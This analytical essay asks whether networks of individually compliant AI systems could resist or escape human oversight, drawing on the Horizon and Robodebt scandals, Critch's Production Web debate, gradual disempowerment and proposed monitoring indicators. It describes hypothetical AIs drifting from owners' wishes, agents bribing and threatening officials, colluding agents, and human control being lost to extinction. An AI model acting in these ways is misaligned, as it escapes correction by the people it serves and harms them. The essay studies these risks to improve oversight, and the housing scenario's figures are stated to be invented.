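The Post Office began installing Horizon in its branches in 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of these branches, and the Post Office held them liable for any shortfall against the cash balance Horizon showed. Faults in the software could make it show a shortfall when no money was missing.

A subpostmaster who couldn't explain a shortfall had few options. Some paid it from their savings. Others signed accounts showing cash they didn't have to keep the branch open, which was itself a crime. The Post Office investigated these cases and, like any company in England and Wales, could bring its own prosecutions. It prosecuted about 700 people between 1999 and 2015, and other authorities prosecuted more than 200. Many pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a charge of theft. The convictions then helped the Post Office argue that Horizon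 was reliable.

A change in the law made Horizon's figures harder to challenge. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, criticised it as ineffective and burdensome. Courts then went back to presuming that a computer was working unless someone produced evidence that it was not. The records that might have given subpostmasters that evidence belonged to the Post Office and to Fujitsu, which ran the software.

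The presumption can mislead a court even if the software is nearly always right. Suppose 14,000 branches each produce a weekly account, and the software creates a false shortfall in one account out of 10,000. The software is 99.99 percent reliable, but it still produces about 73 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes the same number, the software causes half of the shortfalls that investigators see. A court needs to know how often the software is at fault when there is a shortfall, and its overall reliability doesn't show that.

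Contesting a shortfall could also be ruinous. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Yorkshire, called the Post Office's helpline 91 times about shortfalls totalling roughly £25,000. He fought the Post Office's claim in court without a lawyer and lost in 2007. The £321,000 bill for the Post Office's legal costs bankrupted him.

By early 2004, an independent expert in another civil case had concluded that Horizon was defective, and the Post Office had settled. In 2009 the magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters. In July 2013, accountants whom the Post Office had hired reported faults affecting 76 branches. The same month, a barrister warned the Post Office that an expert witness in its prosecutions had failed to disclose bugs he knew about.

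In December 2019, nearly 16 years after the independent expert's finding, the High Court ruled in a case brought by 555 claimants that Horizon's faults could cause false shortfalls. Courts overturned the first criminal convictions a year later, and in May 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed most of those remaining. A public inquiry reported in 2025 that the scandal may have led to at least 13 suicides. The Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption in January 2025, almost 25 years after it came back into use.

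### Not every part complied

Both cases are imperfect examples of system-level resistance because some of the people involved were dishonest. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) quotes the Royal Commission's preface, which describes "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people, found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. One of the two had intentionally misled officials while the department was preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Horizon inquiry found that Post Office staff had maintained that the system's data was always accurate, although some knew or should have known that it was not.

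This dishonesty probably caused much of the delay. If officials had been open with the Ombudsman, he might have questioned Robodebt's legality in April 2017, 31 months before averaging ended. An institution whose staff and software all complied with oversight might therefore correct itself much sooner.

But several of the obstacles did not depend on anyone lying. The budget already relied on Robodebt's savings, the burden of proof fell on people without records, and the tribunal's rulings were unpublished. With Horizon, courts could follow the presumption honestly and still convict an innocent person. These obstacles also made concealment easier, because few outsiders had the evidence to contradict an official who denied there was a problem.

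### Human review under heavy volume

A common safeguard for automated decisions is to have a person check them, but the time available for each check falls as the number of cases rises, unless staffing rises too. Robodebt went from about 20,000 manual reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week, a rate of about 1.04 million a year. If each manual review had taken three hours, the same staff would have had about three and a half minutes to check each case at the new rate. If AI increased the volume another tenfold, they would have 21 seconds. Keeping the three-hour reviews would have required 52 times the original number of staff after the first increase and 520 times after the second.

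Reviewers may also pay less attention as they get used to approving an AI's work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls this "approval fatigue" and argues that overseeing AI weakens the skills that oversight requires. It cites evidence that experienced programmers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume code is correct if it passes its tests. If developers then train agents on people's approvals, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve.

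Figures from working systems suggest that default approval is common. Anthropic reported in 2026 that people using its coding agent approved 93 percent of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. A 2023 ProPublica investigation provides stronger evidence. It found that over two months, doctors at the US health insurer Cigna rejected more than 300,000 payment requests that software had picked out, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is too little time to read a patient's file, though Cigna disputed the report.

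Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that people can judge a search engine's results at their own pace, whereas an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan. They agree that better explanations and logs would help, but point out that explanations can also increase misplaced trust. Their position paper presents no new data, and some of the evidence it cites on declining skills is preliminary, though the calculation of review time holds even if people's skills don't decline.

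Reviewing fewer cases properly may work better than glancing at all of them. With 60,000 hours, staff could spend the full three hours on each of 20,000 randomly chosen cases. If 5 percent of all decisions were wrong, they would find about 1,000 errors, enough to reveal a faulty rule. Another 51,000 people with wrong decisions would still have to wait for the department to fix the rule. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and tracking signs such as review times and how often people overrule the AI.

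Finding errors helps only if someone has to act on them. Robodebt's officials had compared averaged debts with manually calculated ones in 2014 and found that 95 percent differed.

AI could make some faults harder to notice than Robodebt's were. Robodebt's notices didn't explain how the department had calculated a debt, and the obvious mistakes attracted journalists. A language model could give each person a fluent, specific reason for a wrong decision, then answer their complaint in the same way. Automated institutions would also have fewer employees like Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who raised her concerns with supervisors in 2016 and wrote to the head of the department in January 2017. Her warnings didn't stop the scheme, but they left a record that the Royal Commission could use.

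### A scenario: the order that changes nothing

An agency that decides 100,000 claims for housing support a year might use four AIs. One screens claims and tries to make decisions that will survive an appeal. Another hears appeals and checks whether the first applied the rules correctly. A third reports on performance, using figures that must match the agency's records. The fourth drafts new rules, which must be lawful, clear and affordable on the existing budget.

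The agency refuses 30,000 claims a year, 10,000 of them because a document is missing. The minister learns that many of these claimants are eligible but rent informally and have no written lease. She orders the agency to stop refusing claims over missing documents and expects refusals to fall to about 20,000.

1. The drafting AI proposes that a missing document should no longer be a reason for refusal if the rest of the claim shows that the person is probably eligible. A more generous rule would exceed the budget. The minister approves the proposal, which seems to do what she asked.
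2. The screening AI stops refusing claims for missing documents. To decide who is "probably eligible", it looks at how similar claims ended in the past. Nearly all of them ended in refusal, because the old rule required it. The AI therefore refuses 9,800 of the 10,000 claims for insufficient evidence of eligibility.
3. Some of these people appeal. The appeals AI finds that the screening AI applied the new rule correctly, and upholds the refusals.
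4. The reporting AI tells the minister that refusals for missing documents have fallen from 10,000 to zero and that every decision under the new rule has survived appeal. Both statements are true.
5. The new refusals join the agency's records. The following year, the screening AI has even more examples of similar claims that ended in refusal.

Total refusals have fallen by 200 instead of 10,000, so leakage is 0.98. Every AI was accurate by its own measure, but those measures compare decisions only with rules, budgets and other decisions, not with the claimants' circumstances. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, argue that people have to assess the effects of interacting AIs at the level of the whole system.

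When complaints continue, the minister orders that a person check every refusal. The agency's two reviewers have 3,000 working hours a year between them, or about six minutes per case. They read the AI's reason, compare it with the rule and agree.

The minister could still get what she wants. If staff visited 200 of the refused claimants and found that 120 were eligible, she would know that the reports measured the wrong thing. She could then order the agency to pay anyone with a missing document unless it had positive evidence that the person was ineligible, and find the money to do so. All four AIs would obey that order, and would have obeyed it at the start, but the agency's reports gave her no reason to issue it.

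Parts of this scenario resemble Robodebt. Its managers changed the process but kept the averaging, and its defenders cited the Ombudsman's report as evidence that all was well. The closed loop of four AIs is conjecture, and the figures are invented. In most democracies, a claimant could take the agency to a court with a human judge, as Robodebt's victims eventually did. Human officials might well have interpreted the minister's order just as narrowly, although one of them might have visited a claimant and told her what was happening.

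### Is software easier to correct than a bureaucracy?

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan argued in a 2019 *New York Times* article that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. He compared two of his own studies. In one, he and Marianne Bertrand sent employers fictitious job applications. Those with white-sounding names got 50 percent more calls than identical ones with Black-sounding names, but the researchers had no practical way to change how thousands of employers made decisions.

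In the other, he and several colleagues studied software that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software used patients' predicted costs to estimate how ill they were. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on other patients who were equally ill, it underestimated Black patients' needs. The researchers worked with the manufacturer to change what the software predicted, which reduced the bias by 84 percent.

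Robodebt also supports his argument in one respect. Once the minister decided to stop relying on averaging, the department could apply the decision everywhere, and its records helped it identify 381,000 people who were due refunds. If officials in hundreds of offices had each estimated incomes in their own way, some might have continued, and the department would have been unable to trace many victims.

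But deciding to make the correction took longer than carrying it out. Robodebt's minister acted within eight weeks of the Solicitor-General's advice, although getting that advice had taken almost five years of warnings. Fujitsu could fix a bug in Horizon without visiting a branch, but fixing the bug didn't overturn anyone's conviction. Automation greatly shortens the time it takes to carry out a decision to change course, but not necessarily the time it takes to reach one. In both scandals, reaching that decision depended on outsiders with lawyers, publicity or votes. It might take even longer in a state that no longer depended on its citizens.

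Central control makes an automated system faster to correct, but it also lets a mistake affect more people. In September 2016, Robodebt grew from a trial of about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, before anyone had properly evaluated the pilots. A gradual introduction would have kept much of the benefit of central control while limiting how many people an undiscovered fault could hurt.

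AI could also help with the slow work of checking cases. Robodebt's managers gave up on proper investigations because these needed too many staff. An AI agent that could contact employers, read payslips and work out each fortnight's earnings for a few dollars would have removed the main reason for averaging income. Another AI could search thousands of appeals for a common error, including appeals that a department would rather treat as isolated cases. Someone would have to give that second AI access to the appeals and share its findings with people outside the department.

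The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions and a body to audit them. Under the framework, people would have a clear way to seek review of a decision, and the rules that the software follows would be published. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Attorney-General will lead the government's work on regulation. On 7 September 2026, more than three years after the Commission reported, an independent member of parliament introduced her own bill, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026).

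If the department had published Robodebt's rules in 2015, any welfare lawyer could have spotted the income averaging that the Cabinet proposal didn't mention. Publishing the screening AI's written rule in the housing scenario would reveal less, because the rule was reasonable and the fault lay in what the AI had learned from past decisions. To find that fault, an auditor would have to test the AI on claims whose correct outcomes people had established independently, by visiting the claimants if necessary.

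## Could human control be lost for good if every AI serves its owner?

Robodebt and Horizon ended because people outside the institutions responsible could still go to court, publish what they knew and vote. People would lose control permanently only if those routes also failed, across the whole economy and the state. Critch's Production Web, in which governments can't shut down a network of automated companies, is the best-known story of how this might happen without an AI rebellion.

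### The Production Web

The story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* begins with software that advises managers and then replaces them. Companies that are slow to automate fall behind. The most automated companies make deals faster, and those in materials, construction, property and utilities begin trading with one another and with factories whose robots can build almost anything. Soon these companies and factories need nothing from anyone else. Within a few years, software and robots replace most of their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

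At first people are better off, because goods are very cheap. But the companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the records they would have audited. Cheap goods also make it hard to sue the companies, since antitrust policy is based mainly on whether consumers are worse off. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't get past their defences. The companies keep using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until nobody can survive.

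Critch retells the story with different actors.

| Version | What changes | How oversight falls behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Software replaces managers first. | Companies stop using banks. |
| 1b | Software replaces engineers first. | Companies stop using banks. |
| 1c | Banks automate and keep the companies as customers. | Governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies. |
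| 1d | Self-running software agents broker deals and take a cut in a new digital currency. | The agents have arrangements with almost every major company by day 150, before governments can coordinate. |

Humanity dies out in every version, no matter who does the automating. But Critch wrote all four endings, so they illustrate his idea of a RAAP but aren't evidence for it. One reader commented that the stories assume much of the economy always makes the most efficient change, but real companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers may object to changes.

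Version 1d is also a poor example of obedient AI. Its agents give people houses, cars and yachts to discourage regulation, and armed drones threaten some heads of state to get them to cooperate. The slower versions come closer to the strong claim that a system can resist oversight while each AI in it complies.

### Are the AIs in the story misaligned?

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments on the post that the story describes ordinary misalignment. She argued that the management software doesn't pursue its owners' goals, so the remedy is to align each AI with its owner. Critch asked whether she was inferring misalignment from the bad ending or could point to a particular decision that an aligned AI would have made differently.

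Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, fairly warns that if any harmful result counts as evidence of misalignment, the concept explains every failure and nobody can test it. He imagines an AI that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. People at the time could reasonably have called that AI aligned, even if transformers went on to do great harm.

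But Kosoy had evidence beyond the ending. Critch describes the software's true objectives as opaque networks of parameters, which developers had tuned to produce profitable habits. These AIs have goals that differ from their owners', so Kosoy was right about the story as written.

Paul Christiano, who wrote *What failure looks like*, asked at which decision a company stops benefiting its shareholders, and why its AI wouldn't warn the board. Competition can explain why companies produce and reinvest as much as possible, but not how they use the proceeds. A company whose AI served its shareholders would automate just as fast, join the same web and use its wealth for their benefit. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it had worked to build factories.

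Critch replied that human control might be lost for good even then. In the scenario he gave in the discussion, the AI running a company meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the members want. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without consulting it. The AI warns that its decisions will match the members' wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but a company that stopped alone would fall behind.

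Christiano considered this AI misaligned too. He said that a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent is an AI that keeps people happy with each decision while drifting away from what they want. An aligned AI would give back control when its owners asked, and would not continue a plan it knew would kill them.

Part of this disagreement is about what standard an AI should meet. An AI that warns its board and then follows a reckless order is still compliant, but Christiano wants an AI that acts on what its owners really want. AIs that are merely compliant could take part in Critch's race until the end. AIs that met Christiano's standard would tell their boards where the race was heading, and the boards could pass that warning to a government.

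Critch also argued that alignment comes in degrees, and that it is dangerous to treat "very nearly aligned" as "aligned". He illustrated this with 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times, which is practically zero. If an AI gets each decision right with probability 0.9999, it will almost certainly make a mistake in a million decisions, but it will make only about 100 on average. Whether those mistakes lead to disaster depends on whether people can find and undo them, so the calculation is a better argument for keeping systems correctable than for expecting catastrophe.

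Another commenter gave a more convincing answer to Christiano's question about the decisive moment. A company can raise its share price without benefiting its shareholders, for example by polluting the town where they live. Suppose 1,000 companies are each owned by a different thousandth of the population. Each can adopt a process that earns its owners $10 million and does $20 million of damage, spread evenly over the population. A company's owners bear only $20,000 of the damage it causes, so an AI looking after their interests adopts the process. Once every company has done so, each group of owners has gained $10 million and suffered $20 million of damage.

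Each AI in this example correctly judged how its own decision would affect its owners. Kosoy had accepted from the start that AIs with different owners could get stuck this way. The remaining disputes are over whether aligned AIs would agree on a way out, how much a cautious company loses while others race, and whether governments could still stop everyone at once.

### Would aligned AIs reach an agreement?

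Kosoy suggested that people could ask aligned AIs to design the cooperation. She argued that even an uncooperative AI has reason to make itself cooperative if it sees a small chance that its rivals will do the same.

Suppose two companies each decide whether to keep regular board meetings. Each earns 3 if both keep them and 2 if both drop them. If only one drops them, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. Each company does better by dropping the meetings, whatever its rival does. Now suppose one company's AI can make a binding pledge to keep the meetings if, and only if, its rival makes the same pledge. If the rival does, both companies keep the meetings and earn 3. If not, both drop them and earn 2, as they would have anyway. The pledge can't lower a company's earnings, so it is worth making even if a match is unlikely.

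The pledge is riskier if a rival can fake one, because the honest company is then the only one that keeps its meetings, and it earns 1. If the chance of a genuine pledge is *p* and the chance of a fake is *q*, making the pledge changes expected earnings by *p* − *q*, so it pays only if genuine pledges are more likely than fakes. Kosoy's argument therefore depends on AIs being able to verify one another's commitments, as well as on their serving their owners.

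*Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* takes the opposite view from Kosoy's. It argues that bargaining between AIs could fail catastrophically even if each AI is aligned, and that people can't safely leave the problem to the AIs. It considers developers better placed to solve the problem, though not certain to succeed. This worry is much less serious if AIs can verify one another's pledges, but someone would have to build and test the means of verification before the AIs relied on it.

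Critch feared that AIs would cooperate on the wrong things. He expected the parts of rival societies focused on production to work together better than the societies themselves, and eventually to overwhelm them, because output is easier to bargain over than human values. Christiano asked for a concrete example. He objected that an American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese competitors would lose business to them, and that a monopoly would charge other companies as much as it profitably could. Critch answered that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. Christiano's argument was stronger, because companies that served their shareholders would make that deal too, so it gives no advantage to companies that care only about production.

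### The slowdown that led to a lawsuit

In the discussion of his March 2021 post, Critch suggested that antitrust law is one reason boards fail to bargain. Events in September 2026 tested that suggestion.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing development and improving safety. The leaders of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the co-founder of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Amodei wrote that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver from the government. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start work.

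Four subscribers to the companies' AI services sued on 18 September. As Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, in breach of the main US law against agreements among competitors. They want triple damages and a court order. Their complaint relies on public statements and press reports, including confirmation from OpenAI's policy chief that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The subscribers also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk. The complaint contains no leaked documents and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

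The possible damages could discourage even a sincere agreement to slow down, since a company that kept racing would not face such a claim. If a slowdown made 30 million subscriptions worth $1 a month less for a year, the loss would be $360 million, and triple damages would come to $1.08 billion.

Yet courts have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. The wood-pellet sellers would have liked permission to agree on how hard to compete, and competitors have often given safety as a reason for such agreements. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites a 1978 Supreme Court case involving the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court rejected this defence.

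Most of the Chamber's experts opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the competition agencies, which can review a proposed agreement in advance. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. If he is right, companies could share research on safety tests without a waiver. An explicit promise to delay releasing better models would still be much legally riskier.

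Some senators had tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. The idea met strong opposition:

- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.
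- The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", a term for keeping out competitors, in the words of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.
- Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse and proposed their own structure for safety talks.

These events count partly against Critch. Rival leaders endorsed a slowdown within a day of the proposal, so fierce competitors can at least begin to bargain. But they could endorse a slowdown without slowing down, and a pact among four American companies would not bind developers elsewhere, such as DeepSeek. The companies' most promising option is to ask Congress for regulation, which could impose the same limit on every company in the country. The subscribers suing them don't object to that, but President Trump has rejected calls for regulation.

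### How much does caution cost?

A company could stay careful without an agreement if caution cost little, and Christiano thought it would. He imagined an economy in which the average owner reinvests 99 percent of income, while a more humane owner reinvests 95 percent and spends the rest on people. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the more humane owner's share of it would have fallen by about half.

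A simple model makes the loss even smaller. If wealth grows in proportion to the share of income reinvested, the humane owner's wealth grows about 4 percent more slowly than everyone else's. When the rest of the economy has grown by a factor *G*, an owner whose growth rate is lower by a fraction *d* keeps a share of

*G*^(−*d*)

of the original position. For *G* = 10,000 and *d* = 0.04, that is 0.69, a fall of less than a third.

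The result depends heavily on *d*, as the table shows.

| How much more slowly the cautious owner grows | Share kept after 100-fold growth | Share kept after 10,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 83% | 69% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% |
| 50% | 10% | 1% |

Critch accepted that supporting people would take very few resources in the long run, but thought neglecting human values could bring a large advantage early in a race. He described two societies that both want to preserve those values. In one, a group that cares mainly about efficiency gradually gains influence, and its fully automated companies pull ahead. Each step is too small to alarm a regulator. The other society then copies the group to keep up. Christiano asked why people who valued power for its own sake would outcompete people who valued human flourishing but invested just as shrewdly, and Critch never gave a clear reason.

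Neither of them measured the cost of oversight, which varies with the method. As with Robodebt's reviews, checking a random sample costs much less than checking everything. A company that sampled its AI's decisions might be near the top row of the table, while one that approved every decision itself might be near the bottom. But sampling is a poor defence against a single decision that nobody can undo, so a careful company would still have to pay for human approval of those.

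Christiano added that taxes already move far more wealth from people who save to people who spend than his example requires. A government could go further and offset the whole cost of caution by taxing companies that aren't cautious. Companies might then move to countries with lower taxes, but he expected this to happen slowly.

### Could governments still stop everything at once?

Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, thought governments would step in. By his 2021 figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion of the world's roughly $130 trillion in annual output, and China over $14 trillion. Such powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much weaker than imminent extinction. If their AI advisers didn't lie to them about the danger, a few governments could agree to stop it, and each could bear a large sacrifice to do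 so. He added that this might change if AI let small companies or countries match the great powers before those powers acted.

Critch was less confident. He saw at least a 10 percent chance that two or more societies would race each other to give up control of their technology, causing human extinction this century. He put the chance of a takeover by one dominant power at about 3 percent or less. These were personal estimates, and he said both were well below what he would have given three years earlier.

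War might not leave governments time to agree. In Critch's "Flash War", two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons and set their systems to retaliate automatically. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. In a second version, people make the final decision, but they believe a false alarm and have orders to retaliate. Another commenter imagined leaders trusting military AIs too much because the AIs were good at other jobs. Shulman found it implausible that leaders would irrevocably hand such decisions to AIs that couldn't foresee the risk. His argument is persuasive if the AIs are competent and honest, but it doesn't cover leaders who ignore a correct warning because they fear a rival more.

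All of Shulman's reasoning also assumes that governments go on wanting to protect their citizens. That assumption is the target of a later argument.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence bit by bit, without any AI seeking power. They make six claims.

1. The economy, governments and other large systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
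2. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems need human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying for laws that help it replace more.
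6. If the systems drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence events, and may not even be able to survive.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US output, and that about 60 percent of output goes to pay for labour. Consumers can buy things mainly because somebody needs their work. Governments also need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which helps explain why they came to offer education and political rights.

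If taxes on wages supply 80 percent of a government's revenue, a strike by half of all workers cuts that revenue by 40 percent. If AI companies pay most of the tax and taxes on wages supply only 5 percent, the same strike cuts revenue by 2.5 percent. Workers still have the right to strike, but striking puts far less pressure on the government.

The argument about culture is similar. Beliefs that badly harm the people who hold them have tended to die out with their communities, but AIs could keep spreading such beliefs without human help. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example in Sydney, a volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their writing became training data, and other companies' models can now imitate it when given a few lines of instructions.

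In a mild case, people might grow richer while controlling a shrinking part of the economy. In a severe case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy until they couldn't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of control could be permanent. Even brutal regimes have so far needed people, and have eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs, but automated systems might not have that limit.

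They also consider why people wouldn't simply notice and use the state to protect themselves. They answer that companies gaining from automation would use their growing wealth to influence both the state and public opinion. This is the same pressure on overseers described earlier, applied to a whole society, and it can occur without any AI disobeying.

Oil-rich countries offer a rough test of the second claim, because their governments can fund themselves from oil instead of their citizens' work. Saudi Arabia's government provides generous benefits but few political rights, as the theory would predict. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Political institutions can therefore survive, at least for decades, after a government comes to depend less on its citizens' work. But Norway still needs people to run its oil industry, staff its hospitals and serve in its army,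 so it is only a partial test of what full automation would do.

### Critics and replies

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised much the same objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* as Kosoy and Christiano had raised to Critch. He doubted that people would lose control in this way if developers could align each AI with its users at little extra cost. He was more worried that a small group might use AI to seize power.

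David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, conceded that aligning individual AIs might be enough to keep humans in control. He thought the main question was how hard it would be to coordinate. If it was too hard, people might lose control even though they saw it coming. He also thought slow change would make it harder to tell seizing power from merely growing fast enough to keep up.

Greenblatt's objection shows that people can lose control without machines gaining it. If every AI serves its owner, the owners still give the orders, but everyone else could lose their influence for good. The owners would lose control too only if using it put them at a competitive disadvantage, as it does the boards in Critch's story. The argument therefore depends again on how much owners lose to competitors by being cautious.

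Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are doubtful for a different reason. They regard AI as a "normal technology", whose effects depend on the people and institutions that adopt it. Großmann agrees but replies that AI also changes institutions. Slow adoption gives people more time to correct mistakes, but this is a better answer to people who fear a sudden takeover than to Kulveit and colleagues, because people could lose influence gradually, at the pace of ordinary adoption.

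In a paper published in November 2026, Großmann makes the broadest case against relying on alignment. He argues that alignment doesn't "compose": a group of aligned AIs may not be aligned as a group, and an aligned group may still do harm when it interacts with people and institutions. He cites experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, who counted an agent as aligned if it followed its own default opinion. They found that pressure to conform could push a whole population of agents to the opposite opinion. In experiments by Nakamura and colleagues, agents with a shared goal sometimes began to pursue conflicting goals once they could talk privately, although agents that talked about colluding didn't always do it.

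Großmann acknowledges that none of these studies showed that its agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The studies support his claim that aligning individual AIs doesn't guarantee a good result, but they offer little evidence on whether a bad result would be permanent.

One of Critch's own examples suggests that control need not be lost for good. Ensign and colleagues studied software that sends police to places where officers have recorded crime. Officers record more crime where more of them are sent, so the software sends still more, even if every record is accurate. The researchers found that adjusting the data before the software learned from it could stop this loop. A police department could make that change on its own, whereas a company in Critch's race would need its rivals to change too.

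## What early signs would reveal a resistant system?

If someone could show that the system was becoming harder to correct while correcting it was still easy, the companies in Critch's race would have more reason to change course together, and governments would have more reason to make them. That evidence would have to come from measuring the whole system, because every AI in it might pass every test of its own behaviour.

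### Why checking each AI isn't enough

In the fertiliser market, each wholesaler's records would show that its agent had followed instructions, and only the market's total would show that the suspension had barely worked. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the research organisation Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, describes this kind of population-scale monitoring gap. It adds that investigators may be unable to reconstruct an incident even afterwards, because each company keeps its own logs and nothing links one company's entries to another's.

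Testing agents before release has a similar problem, which the institute calls the "joint evaluation gap". A company can't bring its competitors' agents into its own test environment. It can substitute copies of its own agent, but the result then depends on its guesses about how the others behave. Joint tests would be more realistic but would go out of date. A booking agent might pass a test against a handful of rivals and, six months later, compete with dozens for the same slots.

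The operator of a platform where agents interact is better placed to spot early signs. A marketplace, for example, can require sellers to share data as a condition of trading, then look for prices that move together. The open internet has no such operator, and the institute found that nobody has yet built the tools to monitor agents there as a population.

### What to measure

Seven measurements could help reveal a resistant system. Leakage and return time measure resistance directly, and the cost of a stoppage measures dependence. The other four measure conditions that make resistance more likely or harder to notice.

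| Indicator | What it measures | Who holds the data | A likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | The share of a trial intervention's expected effect that the system cancels | A regulator or marketplace that can total the whole market | Demand happens to rise during the trial |
| Return time | How long the system takes to regain half the ground it lost after a push | The same, with frequent readings | A seasonal recovery that would have happened anyway |
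| Cost and longest tolerable length of a stoppage | What people lose each hour, and when serious harm begins | The operator and its customers | Staff are out of practice in the first drill |
| Actions before a human decision | What the system does between an alarm and a decision by someone with authority | Each operator, in its logs | Most of the actions are trivial or easy to undo |
| Override rate | The share of an AI's decisions that human reviewers change | The organisation that employs the reviewers | The rate is low because the AI is accurate |
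| Machine share | The share of dealings with no person on either side | Payment companies and marketplaces | A highly automated market that one exchange can halt |
| Similarity | How often different firms' systems make the same choice in the same case | Nobody, unless a regulator can question every firm | Firms respond sensibly to the same news |

### Trial interventions

A *trial intervention* is a small, temporary order a regulator gives to see how a system reacts. Suppose 100 purchasing agents each buy an equal share of the ingredients for a country's pesticides, and a regulator wants to know whether it could cut production if it had to.

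The regulator pauses 5 of the agents for a week. It expects output to fall by 5 percent, but output falls by only 0.6 percent, so leakage is 1 − 0.6/5, or 0.88. Later it pauses 50 agents for a week. Output falls by 35 percent instead of the expected 50 percent, so leakage is 1 − 35/50, or 0.30.

The remaining agents made up for most of the output lost in the small pause but a much smaller share in the large one, probably because they ran short of spare capacity. In the first trial, 95 agents made up 4.4 percentage points of output, so each bought about 5 percent more than usual. In the second, 50 agents made up 15 points, so each bought 30 percent more. If each agent can add at most 30 percent, and together they replace 88 percent of any loss until they reach that limit, they would reach it when the regulator pauses about 25 agents. Pausing 25 would then cut output by only 3 percent, while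 pausing 75 would cut it by more than 67 percent. A third trial that pauses 25 agents could check this.

Another possible explanation is that the remaining agents needed more than a week to find extra suppliers, in which case leakage from the large pause would have kept rising. The regulator could test this by extending the pause and checking whether output gradually rose.

Pausing 5 agents in the first trial cut output by only 0.6 percent, because the others replaced them. Pausing 50 cut it by 35 percent, not the 6 percent that scaling up the first result would suggest. The regulator can therefore cut production with a large pause, but farmers might then have to go without pesticide. Anyone who had seen only the first trial could have wrongly concluded that pausing agents is useless, or that it is harmless.

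Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue, in a companion paper to their market experiment, that beyond a certain point correcting individual agents no longer restores a system. Trials that pause progressively more agents could test this claim. If leakage stayed near 0.88 however many agents the regulator paused, only an order that reached all of them would work. In the pesticide example, leakage falls as the regulator pauses more agents, so correcting half of them achieves a good deal.

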